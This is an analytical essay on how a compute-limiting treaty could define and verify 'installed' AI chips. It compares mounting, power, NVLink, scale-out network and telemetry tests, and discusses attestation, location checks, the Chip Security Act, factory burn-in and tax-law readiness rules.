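The controller's data travels over the management network to the operator's database, while the driver's reports usually travel over an ordinary network. The operator can then compare the link data a GPU reports with the records of the switches at the other end. Large customers receive copies of the data. NVIDIA (2026), for example, requires cloud companies that supply it with GPU capacity to deliver 99.95% of records within 120 seconds of the measurement. It also requires them to keep the management controllers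 on a restricted network that nobody can reach directly from the internet. An outside body would therefore probably have to get its data from the operator's database or from a program on the servers, both of which the owner controls.

The table shows which reports are available from a compute tray in different states.

| State of the tray | Does its controller respond? | Does the driver report? |
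|---|---|---|
| Rack has no power | No | No |
| Rack has power, tray is off | Yes | No |
| Tray is on, operating system has crashed | Yes | No |
| Tray is on, management cable is unplugged | No | Yes, over another network |
| Tray is on and working normally | Yes | Yes |

A treaty that counts chips "reporting through telemetry" would have to specify which reports qualify. If a response from the controller is enough, four GPUs in a switched-off tray count as installed. If the treaty requires a report from the driver, those GPUs don't count, and neither do GPUs in a tray that has crashed. Accepting either kind of report would exclude only trays without power and those that have lost both connections.

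### Nvidia's six terms for capacity

Cloud companies and their customers also need to agree on when a chip is in service, because money depends on it. Version 2.4 of NVIDIA's requirements (September 2026) defines six terms for this.

| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reserved | The cloud company has committed the capacity to one customer, but may not have handed it over |
| Delivered | The customer has received the reserved capacity and can find it with software |
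| Allocated | The delivered capacity belongs to a particular project, cluster or similar group |
| Healthy | The delivered capacity passes the agreed checks and can perform as promised |
| Available | The healthy capacity is ready for use and not under maintenance |
| In use | The allocated capacity is assigned to a running server, cluster or job |

NVIDIA warns that these terms overlap. A chip running a customer's job is normally reserved, delivered, allocated, healthy and in use at the same time, so a company with 10,000 such chips would get 50,000 if it added up the five figures. The terms are also not successive stages, since a faulty chip can be in use and a healthy one can go unused for weeks.

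"Delivered" is the closest term to "installed". "Reserved" is too early, because a company can reserve chips still in a crate. "In use" depends on what the owner is doing with the chip that day, so it has the same problem as a power test. "Healthy" and "available" exclude chips with faults, while New START's rule for missiles does not exclude faulty ones.

A delivered chip also seems to still count as delivered when someone switches it off. Every server must keep the same identifier for its whole life, even while it is offline for repair, and the operator's records must show separately whether it is on and in use. The software can therefore list a chip that is sending no data.

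NVIDIA wants this list to be the only way to hand over capacity. When a new cluster comes online, racks may change hands every week, and the company refuses to accept handovers by phone, email or Slack. Each new entry must include an identifier and a reason, such as the start of a new project or a return from repair. A treaty body would find the reasons useful because they distinguish growth from maintenance.

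The definition would need some changes, though. A company that builds data centres for its own use never hands its chips to a customer, so none of them would count as delivered. The treaty could replace the handover with the operator's own acceptance of the chips. The 72,000 chips in uncabled racks from the earlier example would also go uncounted, because software can't detect an unconnected rack. NVIDIA's definition also isn't entirely consistent, since a later list of metrics describes delivered chips as already allocated to an account, which would exclude a rack that the customer has received but not yet assigned to anyone.

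The bigger problem is that a cloud company gets paid for the chips its customer can find, while an owner under a cap has an incentive to hide chips. A customer can also check a chip by running a job on it, but a treaty body can't do that with a chip it doesn't know about.

### Signed reports

Attestation makes part of a report harder to fake. The maker gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate that lets others recognise the key's signatures. On request, the chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result. A checking service verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the values the maker published for that firmware. The request normally includes a fresh random number, which the chip also signs, so that the owner can't reuse an old answer.

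Nvidia offers such checks in Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. A small program on each server, called an agent, sends data on the GPUs, their NVLink connections and the network to a service that Nvidia operates. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it can't change a server's settings, and has published its source code. The service runs the signed checks daily or on demand and shows the owner whether each GPU passed.

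With these checks, software could request a signed response from every GPU at a large site in one day, which would save inspectors months of opening trays. The checks would also detect an empty tray, because it could not return four valid signatures.

A valid signature shows that a genuine chip responded with known firmware, but not which tray the chip is in, what work it is doing or how many other chips the owner has. Nor does it make the rest of the telemetry reliable, because readings such as temperature and utilization pass through software on the owner's server, where the owner might alter or withhold them.

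Fleet Intelligence also doesn't cover all chips equally. It can monitor Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but it offers signed checks only for the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, and for Vera Rubin. Google's TPUs and Huawei's chips would need their own systems. A treaty between the United States and China would also have to settle who does the checking, since neither government is likely to rely on a service run by the other country's chipmaker. Chipmakers could give both governments their certificates and reference values, so that each could check the signatures itself.

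### Checking where a chip is

A signed answer can also help to locate a chip. A server in a known place sends the chip a request and times the reply. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Radio signals travel 50% faster, so a cautious inspector would allow 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers in different cities can narrow the area down. Dorsey (2026) mentions in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this method on H100s.

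The method sets only an upper limit on distance. Each extra millisecond the chip takes to compute its signature, or the reply waits in a queue, adds 100 kilometres to that limit. This can be enough to show that a chip is not in a distant country, but it can't distinguish a rack position from the loading bay next to it. If the definition of "installed" depends on a declared site, a location check can show that a chip is far from that site, but inspectors or cameras have to confirm that a nearby chip is in a rack.

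American lawmakers want location checks for a different purpose, to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for exported advanced chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and accepts several kinds of mechanism, including location signals and "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman objects that inspections at predictable times would let an owner move chips before the auditors arrived. The same objection would apply to a count of installed chips on a date known in advance.

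The Chip Security Act has moved quickly in recent weeks, but as of December 5, 2026, it was not yet law. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip bills for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

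Nvidia has also changed its position on monitoring. When it announced the software behind Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it called the software optional and told Wccftech that customers who installed it could see which country a chip was operating in. Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026 and was free to owners (Converge Digest, 2026). Faisal reports that on November 30 Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Faisal adds that the software can track chips for American government audits.

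Neither the bill nor the software would provide the count a treaty needs. The bill covers exported chips, so it would miss those that stay in the United States. Under its strictest option, a GPU would signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). A chip in a crate would send nothing, and neither would one that its owner never connected to an outside network. Fleet Intelligence also can't report from a tray that is switched off, because its agent runs on the server's operating system.

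In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that it considers large-scale monitoring practical, though monitoring cooperative customers is much easier than catching smugglers.

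### When a chip stops reporting

A telemetry test is hardest to interpret when no report arrives. The chip may be in storage or broken, a technician may have unplugged a cable, or the owner may have moved the chip to a secret data centre. The treaty body cannot distinguish between these cases from the missing report alone.

Some gaps in telemetry are inevitable. If each of a million chips sent one record a minute, a network that met NVIDIA's target of 99.95% could still deliver 500 records late every minute. Counting every chip that has reported in the past day or week would cover these delays, but not the gaps from repairs, which can last much longer.

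The operator's other records can help explain a gap in telemetry. NVIDIA requires its cloud suppliers to record when each repair began and ended, which server it affected and what was wrong. A switch might show that the chip's link is still active, or the management controller might respond and confirm that the tray is off. A rack that draws 100 kilowatts while its GPUs are all reporting no telemetry is probably computing. These records and signals are most useful when the chip is still in place. If the whole tray has been removed, its controller, links and power draw disappear together, and only a visit or a credible record of where it went can show what happened.

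The treaty could count only the chips that report, or it could count every registered chip unless the owner shows that it is in storage. The choice makes a large difference to the country in the earlier example, which has 950,000 running chips, 72,000 chips in uncabled racks and a cap of one million. Suppose it also has 100,000 registered chips in a warehouse that inspectors have sealed. The table shows how the count changes over a series of events, each adding to the ones above it.

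| Event | Chips that report | Registered chips not shown to be stored |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 950,000 | 1,022,000 |
| Faults silence 10,000 running chips | 940,000 | 1,022,000 |
| The owner secretly moves 50,000 running chips to an undeclared site | 890,000 | 1,022,000 |
| Inspectors seal the 72,000 uncabled chips in a warehouse | 890,000 | 950,000 |

Counting only chips that report gives the owner a reason to hide some. After the secret move, the country appears to be 110,000 chips under its cap, so it could openly connect that many more while the hidden ones kept working. Counting every registered chip by default removes this reason, because hiding 50,000 chips then creates no room under the cap, though it doesn't help find chips that are hidden anyway.

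That rule counts too many chips. In the last row, the 10,000 chips with faults still count although they can't compute. Owners would have to repair the chips, move them to sealed storage or let inspectors confirm their destruction, and they would complain about having to do this because other people are suspicious. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has the same drawback because it treats broken chips as functional. The overcounting seems acceptable because an honest owner knows where its broken chips are and can prove it far more easily than an inspector can disprove a false excuse.

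Both rules depend on a complete register, because nobody would notice if an unregistered chip failed to report. Chips therefore have to be registered at the factory, and a country that had many chips before the treaty would have to declare them all and let inspectors look for any it left out.

Telemetry is also poor evidence that a chip is in storage, since a stored chip has no power and sends nothing. To check stored chips, inspectors could choose some sealed trays at random, switch them on in a test rack and request signed responses from the GPUs. Correct responses would confirm that the trays still contained the listed chips.

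### How much owners would have to disclose

An outsider would learn a great deal about an owner's business from detailed telemetry. A sharp rise in power across 20,000 GPUs can mark the start of a training run, and the regular dips that follow can show how often the run saves its progress. Utilization data would show a competitor how much spare capacity the owner has, and serial numbers might reveal the owner's suppliers and the size of its purchases. Governments have further reasons for secrecy if military or intelligence agencies use the chips.

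Most of this data is unnecessary for a count. A daily report could consist of an identifier, the site, the time and a signature, with no information about the chip's work. At 100 bytes each, daily reports from a million chips would total 100 megabytes, about the size of a short video.

The identifiers need not be real serial numbers; NVIDIA lets its cloud suppliers use disguised ones as long as each chip's identifier stays the same. A treaty body could then see that the same 40,000 chips had reported from a site for a year without matching them to a purchase. The owner would have to mix a secret value into each identifier, because serial numbers follow patterns and an outsider could otherwise disguise every likely number in the same way and look for matches. The treaty body would also need to prevent one chip from having two identifiers, or two chips from sharing one. During a visit, inspectors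 could pick identifiers at random and have the owner reveal the serial numbers behind them.

The dispute over the Chip Security Act has raised a related fear that whoever can monitor a chip might also be able to control it. Nvidia has said that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring any of these. It also argues that location signals protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. A promise in an American law would mean little to a foreign government, but a read-only agent with public source code would at least let that government's engineers check what the software collects.

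If the treaty body can't see power or utilization, it has fewer clues to explain a missing report. The parties could agree that the owner keeps detailed records on site and shows inspectors only the part that relates to a particular gap in reporting. An owner worried about secrecy could then avoid most disclosure by keeping its chips reporting.

### Telemetry in New START

New START also had rules on telemetry, but there the word meant data that a missile broadcasts during a test flight, such as its speed and the performance of its engines. Under START I, the two sides had to share such data from nearly all their flight tests and could encrypt it only in limited cases. The data helped each side work out how much weight the other's missiles could carry, which START I limited. New START had no such limit, so the data was less necessary, and the two countries agreed to exchange it for at most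 five test flights a year.

Flight-test telemetry played no part in deciding whether a missile was deployed. A missile in a silo transmits nothing, so a test based on transmissions would have found no deployed missiles. The telemetry showed what a missile could do. The closest equivalent for chips is a speed test, which could help the parties convert a new chip model into H100-equivalents.

New START used declarations, unique identifiers and inspections to track which missiles were deployed, and each country notified the other of changes. A missile kept its existing status unless a notice arrived. The treaty therefore worked much more like a rule that counts every registered chip by default than one that counts only chips that report.

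Telemetry could still keep a register of chips up to date, as notifications did for missiles. If owners replaced 1% of a million chips each month, about 330 chips a day would change status, too many for diplomats to report by hand. Telemetry could record these changes automatically, while inspectors checked a sample of the entries.

New START also prohibited concealment that interfered with the other side's satellites and other means of verification. A chip treaty could similarly forbid owners from cutting off a chip's reports to hide the chip. To prove a violation, inspectors would have to show that the owner stopped the reports deliberately, which is difficult because cables and controllers fail every day in a large data centre. It would be easier to require the owner to explain each long gap and to treat a missing explanation as a violation.

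## How the tests treat partly installed racks

All four tests count chips running in a full cluster as installed, and almost every version of the tests excludes a loose module in a box. The result depends on the test for five common states between these extremes. The table applies the tests to a GB300 rack and its parts, using two versions each of the mounting and network tests. The power test requires the compute tray to be on, and the telemetry test requires a report from the GPU's driver.

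| State | In a server | In a declared position | Tray on | Registered on NVLink | On the scale-out network | Driver reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in a full cluster | Installed | Installed | Installed | Installed | Installed | Installed |
| Powered rack, no scale-out network | Installed | Installed | Installed | Installed | Stored | Installed |
| Rack in place, no power | Installed | Installed | Stored | Stored | Stored | Stored |
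| Finished rack in a warehouse | Installed | Stored | Stored | Stored | Stored | Stored |
| Single rack under test at the factory | Installed | Stored | Installed | Installed | Stored | Installed |
| Tray removed for repair | Installed | Stored | Stored | Stored | Stored | Stored |
| Loose boxed module | Stored | Stored | Stored | Stored | Stored | Stored |

The rack in the warehouse and the tray under repair get the same result in every column, although the tray may need only a new drive while the rack may need a new data hall. The rack at the factory passes more tests than the unpowered rack in the data hall, even though the factory rack still has to be shipped overseas.

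### A powered rack without a scale-out network

This rack has power, coolant and working NVLink switches, but lacks the cables, optics or switches that would connect it to other racks. It can still run jobs that fit within one rack, since they don't need the scale-out network. In SiliconANGLE's *Powering AI agents* (2026), a report on an event that CoreWeave sponsored, an Nvidia product leader says any GPU in such a rack can reach any other at the same speed.

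Serving a large model usually doesn't take more than one rack. Dell's chief technology officer told SiliconANGLE that most trillion-parameter models no longer fit on a standard eight-GPU server at full performance and need a 72-GPU rack. Dell sells these racks, so it has an interest in saying this, but a GB300 rack has about 30 times the memory of an eight-GPU H100 server. NVIDIA's page on a single rack of its newer Vera Rubin system includes projected performance for models with 235 billion to two trillion parameters.

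The rack also exceeds the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Its 72 GPUs come to about 182 H100-equivalents (about 11 times the limit) if inspectors compare 16-bit speeds, and about 270 (about 17 times the limit) by the draft's other measure.

The missing network mainly slows training, though less than one might expect. CoreWeave's *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production* reports that 8,192 GPUs in GB300 racks took 2.02 minutes to complete a standard training benchmark on a model with 671 billion parameters. The benchmark measures the time to reach a set level of quality, which is a small part of a full training run. When CoreWeave doubled the number of GPUs, the time fell by almost half. If this scaling held down to one rack, that rack would complete the benchmark in just under four hours.

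A single rack is too slow for the largest training runs. If its chips averaged 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, it could repeat the training of Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet, in about 80 days, but a run of 10^26 operations would take it 44 years. A test that counts chips as installed only once they are connected to the scale-out network therefore correctly leaves a lone rack out of the capacity for the largest training runs, but it also leaves out a machine that can serve some of the largest models to paying customers.

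If the parts are on site, the rack can join a cluster within hours. At two minutes per cable, one technician needs about two and a half hours to connect all 72 GPUs.

### Waiting for optics

The optical parts for a rack may not be on site. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* summarises an August 2026 report by LightCounting, an optics market research firm, and adds that demand for high-speed data centre optics exceeds supply by roughly 30%. The worst shortage is in indium phosphide lasers, because there is a long wait for the equipment that makes the material. Cloud companies that used to buy from two or three suppliers now buy from five to seven, and must check that each one's products work.

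The three-layer network described earlier has about three cables per GPU. If all of them are optical, with a transceiver at each end, one rack accounts for 432 transceivers. With demand 30% above supply, makers can fill about 77% of orders. If the shortage fell evenly on 1,000 new racks and each needed its full set of transceivers, about 230 racks, with 16,600 GPUs, would be waiting at any time.

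That estimate is probably too high. Buyers often order more than they need during a shortage, which inflates demand. An operator can also give every rack three-quarters of its cables and accept a slower network, rather than leave some racks unconnected. A shortage of optics could therefore reduce bandwidth across a whole site without leaving any racks whose status inspectors would dispute.

It is hard to establish how long racks wait for optics. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog names no data centre with idle racks and gives no waiting times, and operators have little reason to advertise such delays. If a treaty excused racks that lack optics, there would be no public record of normal delays against which to judge an owner's excuse. An owner could also cause the shortage by ordering too few transceivers.

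A technician can replace a failed transceiver in about two minutes. Repairs can take longer on new switches with co-packaged optics, where the parts that turn electrical signals into light sit beside the switch chip. These switches use less power, but a fault can require a new board or a whole new switch. If a test requires a live scale-out link, each such fault could remove dozens of GPUs from the count until the replacement arrives.

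### Missing NVLink switches or a missing management network

Missing NVLink switches affect a rack differently from missing optics. According to NVIDIA's *Verifying*, a guide to checking the health of a rack, each GPU has 18 links to the nine switch trays. These are the GPU's only NVLink connections, so even the four GPUs in one compute tray can reach each other over NVLink only through the switches.

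If one switch tray is missing and the links are spread evenly, every GPU in the rack loses two of its 18 links, and with them a ninth of its NVLink bandwidth. NVIDIA requires all 18 links to be up before the rack passes, and warns that a GPU with an inactive link can't interact with the others. The requirement makes sense for a customer who has paid for the full bandwidth. In a treaty, it would let an owner take 72 GPUs off the count by pulling out one switch tray. A technician could reverse this by pushing the tray back in and restarting the rack.

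With all nine switch trays missing, the rack becomes 18 separate servers, each with four GPUs. Each server has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for a model with several hundred billion parameters. Each also has its own adapters for the scale-out network, so the 18 servers could join a cluster without NVLink. However, the GPUs might not start at all, because they normally have to register with the switches first. Nvidia documents a way around this for H100 servers, but it may not work in the rack.

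The management network is the cheapest of the three to replace. Without it, operators can't reach the controllers that turn trays on and off, but a technician can also turn on the compute trays by hand, according to NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Power On and Bring Up*. The trays still need some Ethernet connection to share memory across the rack, and the NVLink switches need one so that the operator can configure them. An ordinary Ethernet switch and a few dozen cables would probably be enough, and most data centres have both in stock.

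| What is missing | GPUs that can work as one machine | What the owner needs to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-out network | 72 | Optics, cables and switches |
| All NVLink switch trays | 4, if the software lets them start | Nine switch trays made for this rack |
| Management network | 72, if another Ethernet network connects the trays | An ordinary Ethernet switch and cables |

Missing NVLink switch trays are the best evidence that an owner isn't about to use the rack at full strength, because the owner can't easily buy substitutes. If the treaty gave any credit for a missing network, inspectors would have to confirm that the switch trays were in sealed storage elsewhere. A missing management network deserves no credit, since the GPUs can compute without it and its absence mainly makes them harder to monitor.

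### Where a new rack can stall

A rack that has all its parts can still be delayed while the operator brings it into service. NVIDIA advises operators to turn on the NVLink switches before the compute trays. Otherwise, they have to restart every tray so that the GPUs can communicate properly.

The switches' factory configuration is generally wiped before the rack reaches the customer. A rack whose GPUs all registered at the factory therefore fails the network test when it arrives. The operator has to choose one switch, usually the lowest in the rack, to run the controlling software, and give it a file that describes the rack's layout. In a sample log from NVIDIA, the automatic set-up of a switch took 1 minute and 51 seconds.

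The operator then turns on one compute tray, and turns on the other 17 only after the first has loaded its operating system. If the first tray fails, the remaining 68 GPUs stay off, even though the rack has power, cooling and working switches. The cause could be as minor as a mistyped password, but under the power test, at most four GPUs would count as installed.

NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* describes further interruptions. The operator updates the compute trays' firmware in two stages and cuts the power completely after each. The NVLink switches get three firmware updates, with a restart after each. All compute trays must also be off while the operator sets up a backup for the server that manages the cluster, so an inspector who applied the power test then would find no installed chips.

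The same checklist is less strict about the scale-out network. Operators need to check the compute trays' InfiniBand connections only "if configured", and the recommended time to finish setting up the software that manages the InfiniBand network is after the cluster is operational in Nvidia's main management system. Another item does require InfiniBand connectivity, so Nvidia clearly expects most customers to have it. But its engineers evidently think a rack can run before the scale-out network is ready.

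Near the end, the operator confirms that the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to servers, detects every GPU, and then runs a test job. This job has a date and leaves a record, but it would be a weak marker of installation for a treaty because the operator decides when to run it. An owner close to its cap could put off the official test job for a year and run real work in the meantime, since a rack that can run a test job can run any other.

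The inventory records may be more useful to inspectors than the test job. Before the trays are powered on, the operator enters them in its management database, often from an inventory file supplied by the factory. Inspectors could compare that file with the database and with what is in the rack while the rack is still powered off.

### Published completion times

Companies' published times for bringing racks into service range from half an hour to several months. Much of the difference comes from which events they treat as the start and end of the process.

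The server maker ASUS says, based on its own field data, that deploying a GB200 or GB300 rack takes about 30 minutes. In that time its software configures the operating systems, sets up the cluster and prepares the storage and monitoring services. The figure presumably excludes delivering the rack and connecting power, coolant and cables. It is a good estimate of how quickly an owner could finish a rack that lacked only its software.

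CoreWeave says it brought GB300 racks into its cloud service "in a matter of weeks", which includes connecting them to its own software for scheduling and repairs. On June 1, 2026, CoreWeave announced that it had become the first cloud company to validate one of the newer Vera Rubin racks. Patrizio (2026) reported in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* on October 1 that customers could use them. The four months between these dates probably include the wait for more racks, so they are a poor measure of how long any single rack took.

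Reports have put the validation of that first Vera Rubin rack at 147 hours, but the figure doesn't appear in CoreWeave's own main accounts. The company's June announcement describes "rigorous system-level validation", and its longer technical article mentions validation and diagnostics, both without a duration. The figure is weak evidence until a primary source turns up. If it is right, the rack spent just over six days in validation with no customer using it, and during that time it would probably have passed all the tests for installation except perhaps the one for a scale-out link.

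Cloud companies also define "ready" more strictly than a treaty needs to. CoreWeave argues that putting GPUs in a rack and supplying power and cooling is no longer enough, because a customer needs the whole system to run for perhaps two weeks without stalling. But a cluster that crashes after ten days has still done ten days of computing, so a treaty should not let owners leave chips out of the count until they are reliable enough to sell.

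### Racks without power or still in a warehouse

An unpowered rack in the data hall may need only its breaker closed, or it may need a new grid connection. The table puts both cases in the same row because most of the tests give the same result for each.

Cooling creates a similar problem. Each of CoreWeave's Vera Rubin racks has software-controlled valves, so the company can cut off the coolant to one rack for maintenance while its neighbours keep running. CoreWeave told SiliconANGLE that it can control a single valve in less than a second. An operator may therefore be able to return a rack with no coolant flow to service with a single command. If a treaty treated racks without coolant as not installed, it should require a physical gap in the coolant line, such as hoses that technicians have removed and inspectors have sealed away.

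A finished rack in a warehouse has the same parts as the unpowered one, but someone has to move it. A Vera Rubin rack weighs about two tons, according to ASUS, which ships it on an air-cushioned vehicle in vibration-absorbing packaging. If a position with power and coolant is available nearby, moving, connecting and starting the rack might take a few days. If no power is available, as with Amazon's racks, it could take as long as finishing a data centre.

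Nobody outside the building can see a breaker close, but the other side can observe a rack being moved from a warehouse to its position in a data center. A truck has to carry each two-ton rack from one declared place to the other, and inspectors can watch both doors with cameras. Distinguishing between racks in a warehouse and racks in position is therefore somewhat useful even when the trip is short.

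### Trays under repair and loose modules

When a compute tray fails, a technician pulls it out and the rack loses four GPUs. The other 68 can usually keep running. If the operator has a spare tray, the rack can be complete again after a swap and a stress test of about 20 minutes. The broken tray may be gone much longer if it has to go back to the manufacturer.

Large operators try to make these swaps routine. Software at CoreWeave detects an unhealthy server and starts the replacement automatically. According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of cloud companies, this is especially difficult for CoreWeave because it rents out whole physical machines, which take longer to prepare for a customer than virtual ones.

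Under a rule based on positions, the swap has no lasting effect on the count, because a working tray replaces a broken one. But an owner over its cap could remove 1,000 healthy trays without replacing them, label them as broken and report 4,000 fewer installed GPUs. START I's rule for silos would address this, because each emptied position would still count as full until a new tray filled it or inspectors confirmed that the old one was in sealed storage or destroyed. The rule would have little effect on an honest operator, since most repairs are short and four GPUs rarely determine whether a country is over its limit.

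A loose module, such as the two-GPU board from a GB300 tray, is the furthest from use. The time needed to build it into a working tray depends on the design. NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin tray has no internal cables, fans or hoses, which shortens assembly that used to take hours. A plug-in card needs only a free slot and takes about five minutes to install.

A treaty that leaves loose modules out of the count relies partly on assembly being slow, and manufacturers are working to speed it up. The parties would have to reassess the reversal time for each new generation of hardware. They might also track empty trays, since a warehouse with 1,000 boxed modules and 500 empty trays is much closer to a working cluster than one with only the modules.

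### Racks under test at the factory

In a test called burn-in, the maker runs a rack under heavy load before shipping it, so that weak parts fail at the factory and not in the customer's data centre. ASUS describes six stages for a Vera Rubin rack. Its engineers check the hardware, the start-up firmware and the management controllers. They then switch the power on and off repeatedly, run the GPUs under stress, check the NVLink connections with Nvidia's tools, and measure how fast data moves between GPUs. A rack that fails any stage can't go on to the next until the engineers find and fix the cause.

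While a rack's GPUs are under load before the maker ships it, they draw more power than many chips in a customer's data hall, although they have no users. Under the power, NVLink and telemetry tests, the rack would count as installed during that time, drop out of the count when the maker shipped it, and return to the count weeks later in another country.

The number of chips in this state could be large. If a maker finishes 50 racks a day and tests each for two days, it always has 100 racks under test, with 7,200 GPUs. The two days is an assumption, because ASUS doesn't publish the length of its tests. The number may also grow. Gayton (2026) reports in *Dell and CoreWeave focus on AI infrastructure reliability* that the two companies are running hardware diagnostics earlier, which could move some testing from the data hall back to the factory.

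An exception like New START's for bombers at production sites would leave chips in racks undergoing burn-in out of the installed count. But unlike a half-built bomber, which can't fly a mission, a rack in burn-in already runs at full load, and nothing in the hardware stops the maker from using it for useful work.

An exception based on purpose, like the treaty's for test launchers, would be even easier to abuse. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) describes a visit to a previously undisclosed laboratory near Nvidia's headquarters, where a Vera Rubin rack was running OpenAI workloads. Testing a new product with a real customer's work is sensible engineering, and one rack hardly matters. But CoreWeave has a "production-scale validation lab", where customers run their own training jobs before they commit to a larger purchase. If "testing" were enough for an exemption,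 an inspector would have to decide which of these jobs were tests.

Limiting how long each rack can spend under test doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the maker with 100 racks on its test floor connected them into one cluster and used them to train a model. Every two days it would save its progress, ship the racks and continue training on the next 100. No rack would stay longer than a genuine test requires. Running 7,200 GPUs at a time at 40% of their rated speed, the maker would complete 10^26 operations in a little over five months.

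The exception therefore needs a limit on how many chips can be powered on at once at each factory, much as New START allowed each country only ten test bombers. The parties could set the limit from the factory's declared output and the normal length of its tests, and count any chips above it as installed. They could also forbid the maker to connect more racks than the test requires. Many tests use only one rack, so the maker would need to explain a floor with 100 racks on one scale-out network. Makers that sell complete clusters have to test them as clusters, so inspectors could ask these makers for the customer's order and check that the same serial numbers arrive at the declared data hall.

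## Combining the tests into one counting rule

The choice of test matters most to a country near its limit. A hypothetical country owns 10,000 chips and may have at most 7,500 installed. It runs 6,000 in full clusters and has 1,000 in powered racks without a scale-out network. Another 1,200 are in unpowered racks in the data hall, and 1,000 are in finished racks in a warehouse. A factory is testing 300, technicians are repairing trays that hold 100, and the remaining 400 are loose.

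| Test | Chips it counts | Against the cap of 7,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted in any server | 9,600 | 2,100 over |
| Mounted in a position in a declared data hall | 8,200 | 700 over |
| Drawing power | 7,300 | 200 under |
| Registered on the scale-up network | 7,300 | 200 under |
| Reporting to an outside body | 7,000 | 500 under |
| On the scale-out network | 6,000 | 1,500 under |

The power and telemetry counts differ by 300 because the chips on the factory's test floor draw power but report only to the maker.

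With the same chips in the same places, the country exceeds its cap under either mounting test and stays within it under the other four. The highest and lowest counts differ by 3,600 chips, more than a third of the fleet. A low count also leaves room to expand. Under the scale-out test, the country could add 1,500 chips to its clusters and only just reach the cap, with 8,500 chips running in its data halls.

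### Requiring all the tests, or any of them

Combining several tests, as a cautious negotiator might want to do, gives the same counts as using single tests. Requiring a chip to pass every test gives 6,000, the scale-out count, because a chip on the scale-out network normally passes all the others too. Requiring it to pass at least one gives 9,600, the plain mounting count, because a chip that passes any test is already in a server. With the four basic tests of server mounting, power, scale-out network and telemetry, requiring at least two gives 7,300, the same as power alone, and requiring at least three gives 7,000, the same as telemetry alone.

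The rules differ more in how an owner can get around them.

| Rule | Count | How an owner removes a working chip from the count |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 6,000 | Fail any one test, for example by stopping the chip's reports |
| Any test | 9,600 | Take the chip out of its server |
| Declared position, with exceptions | 8,200 before exceptions | Take the chip out of the data hall, or prove an exception |

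Under the all-tests rule, the owner could cut off telemetry from all 6,000 clustered chips and report none installed while they kept working. The any-test rule prevents this, but it includes the racks in the warehouse and so has all the faults of the plain mounting test. The position rule seems the best starting point, because removing a chip from the count requires either physical work or evidence.

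### A readiness test from tax law

Another way to combine the tests is to ask more broadly whether the chip is ready for use. American tax law has long applied this test to business equipment. A company can start deducting a machine's cost over time once the machine is "placed in service". The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defines this as the moment when the machine first reaches "a condition or state of readiness and availability for a specifically assigned function", so it doesn't have to be running.

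An Internal Revenue Service regulation on an investment tax credit uses the same words and gives examples. Replacement parts that a company sets aside for a particular machine are in service. Working farm equipment is in service even if the farmer can't practicably use it until the next year, and equipment that works is in service even while it is being tested to eliminate defects. Parts for building a new machine and fruit trees too young to produce income are not in service.

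These examples settle some of the cases in the invented fleet. The 400 loose chips are like parts for building a machine, so they don't count. The 300 at the factory probably don't count either, because they are goods for sale, not equipment the maker acquired for its own use. The 100 in broken trays don't count because they aren't ready for any use. The 2,200 chips in unpowered and warehoused racks might be ready, like the farm equipment that is complete and waiting for its season, or they might not be, because they have no electricity. The 1,000 chips without a scale-out network are ready if their function is to serve models, but not if it is to train in a large cluster. The readiness count could therefore range from 6,000 to 9,200.

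The outcome of a tax dispute over a private jet depended on the jet's "assigned function". Michael Brown, who sold very large life insurance policies, took ownership of the jet on December 30, 2003, and claimed a deduction of more than $11 million for that year, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Placed in service date*. The Tax Court disallowed the deduction because the jet was not yet in service, even though it had already flown. The Tax Adviser calls it a common misconception that using an asset is enough to place it in service.

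Taxpayers usually want an early date, so a strict reading of "ready" protects the government. In a chip treaty, the same reasoning would help an owner under a cap, who wants a late date. The owner could say that its chips' assigned function is to train models in a cluster of 100,000, and that the 60,000 already serving customers are not in service until the cluster is complete. The treaty could prevent this by defining the assigned function as performing any computation. The parties would still have to agree on what "ready" means for a rack without power, and they would have no shared court to decide. Even within one country, tax authorities and courts have sometimes read the requirement narrowly and then reversed course, according to another article in The Tax Adviser, on whether moving a production facility changes its in-service date.

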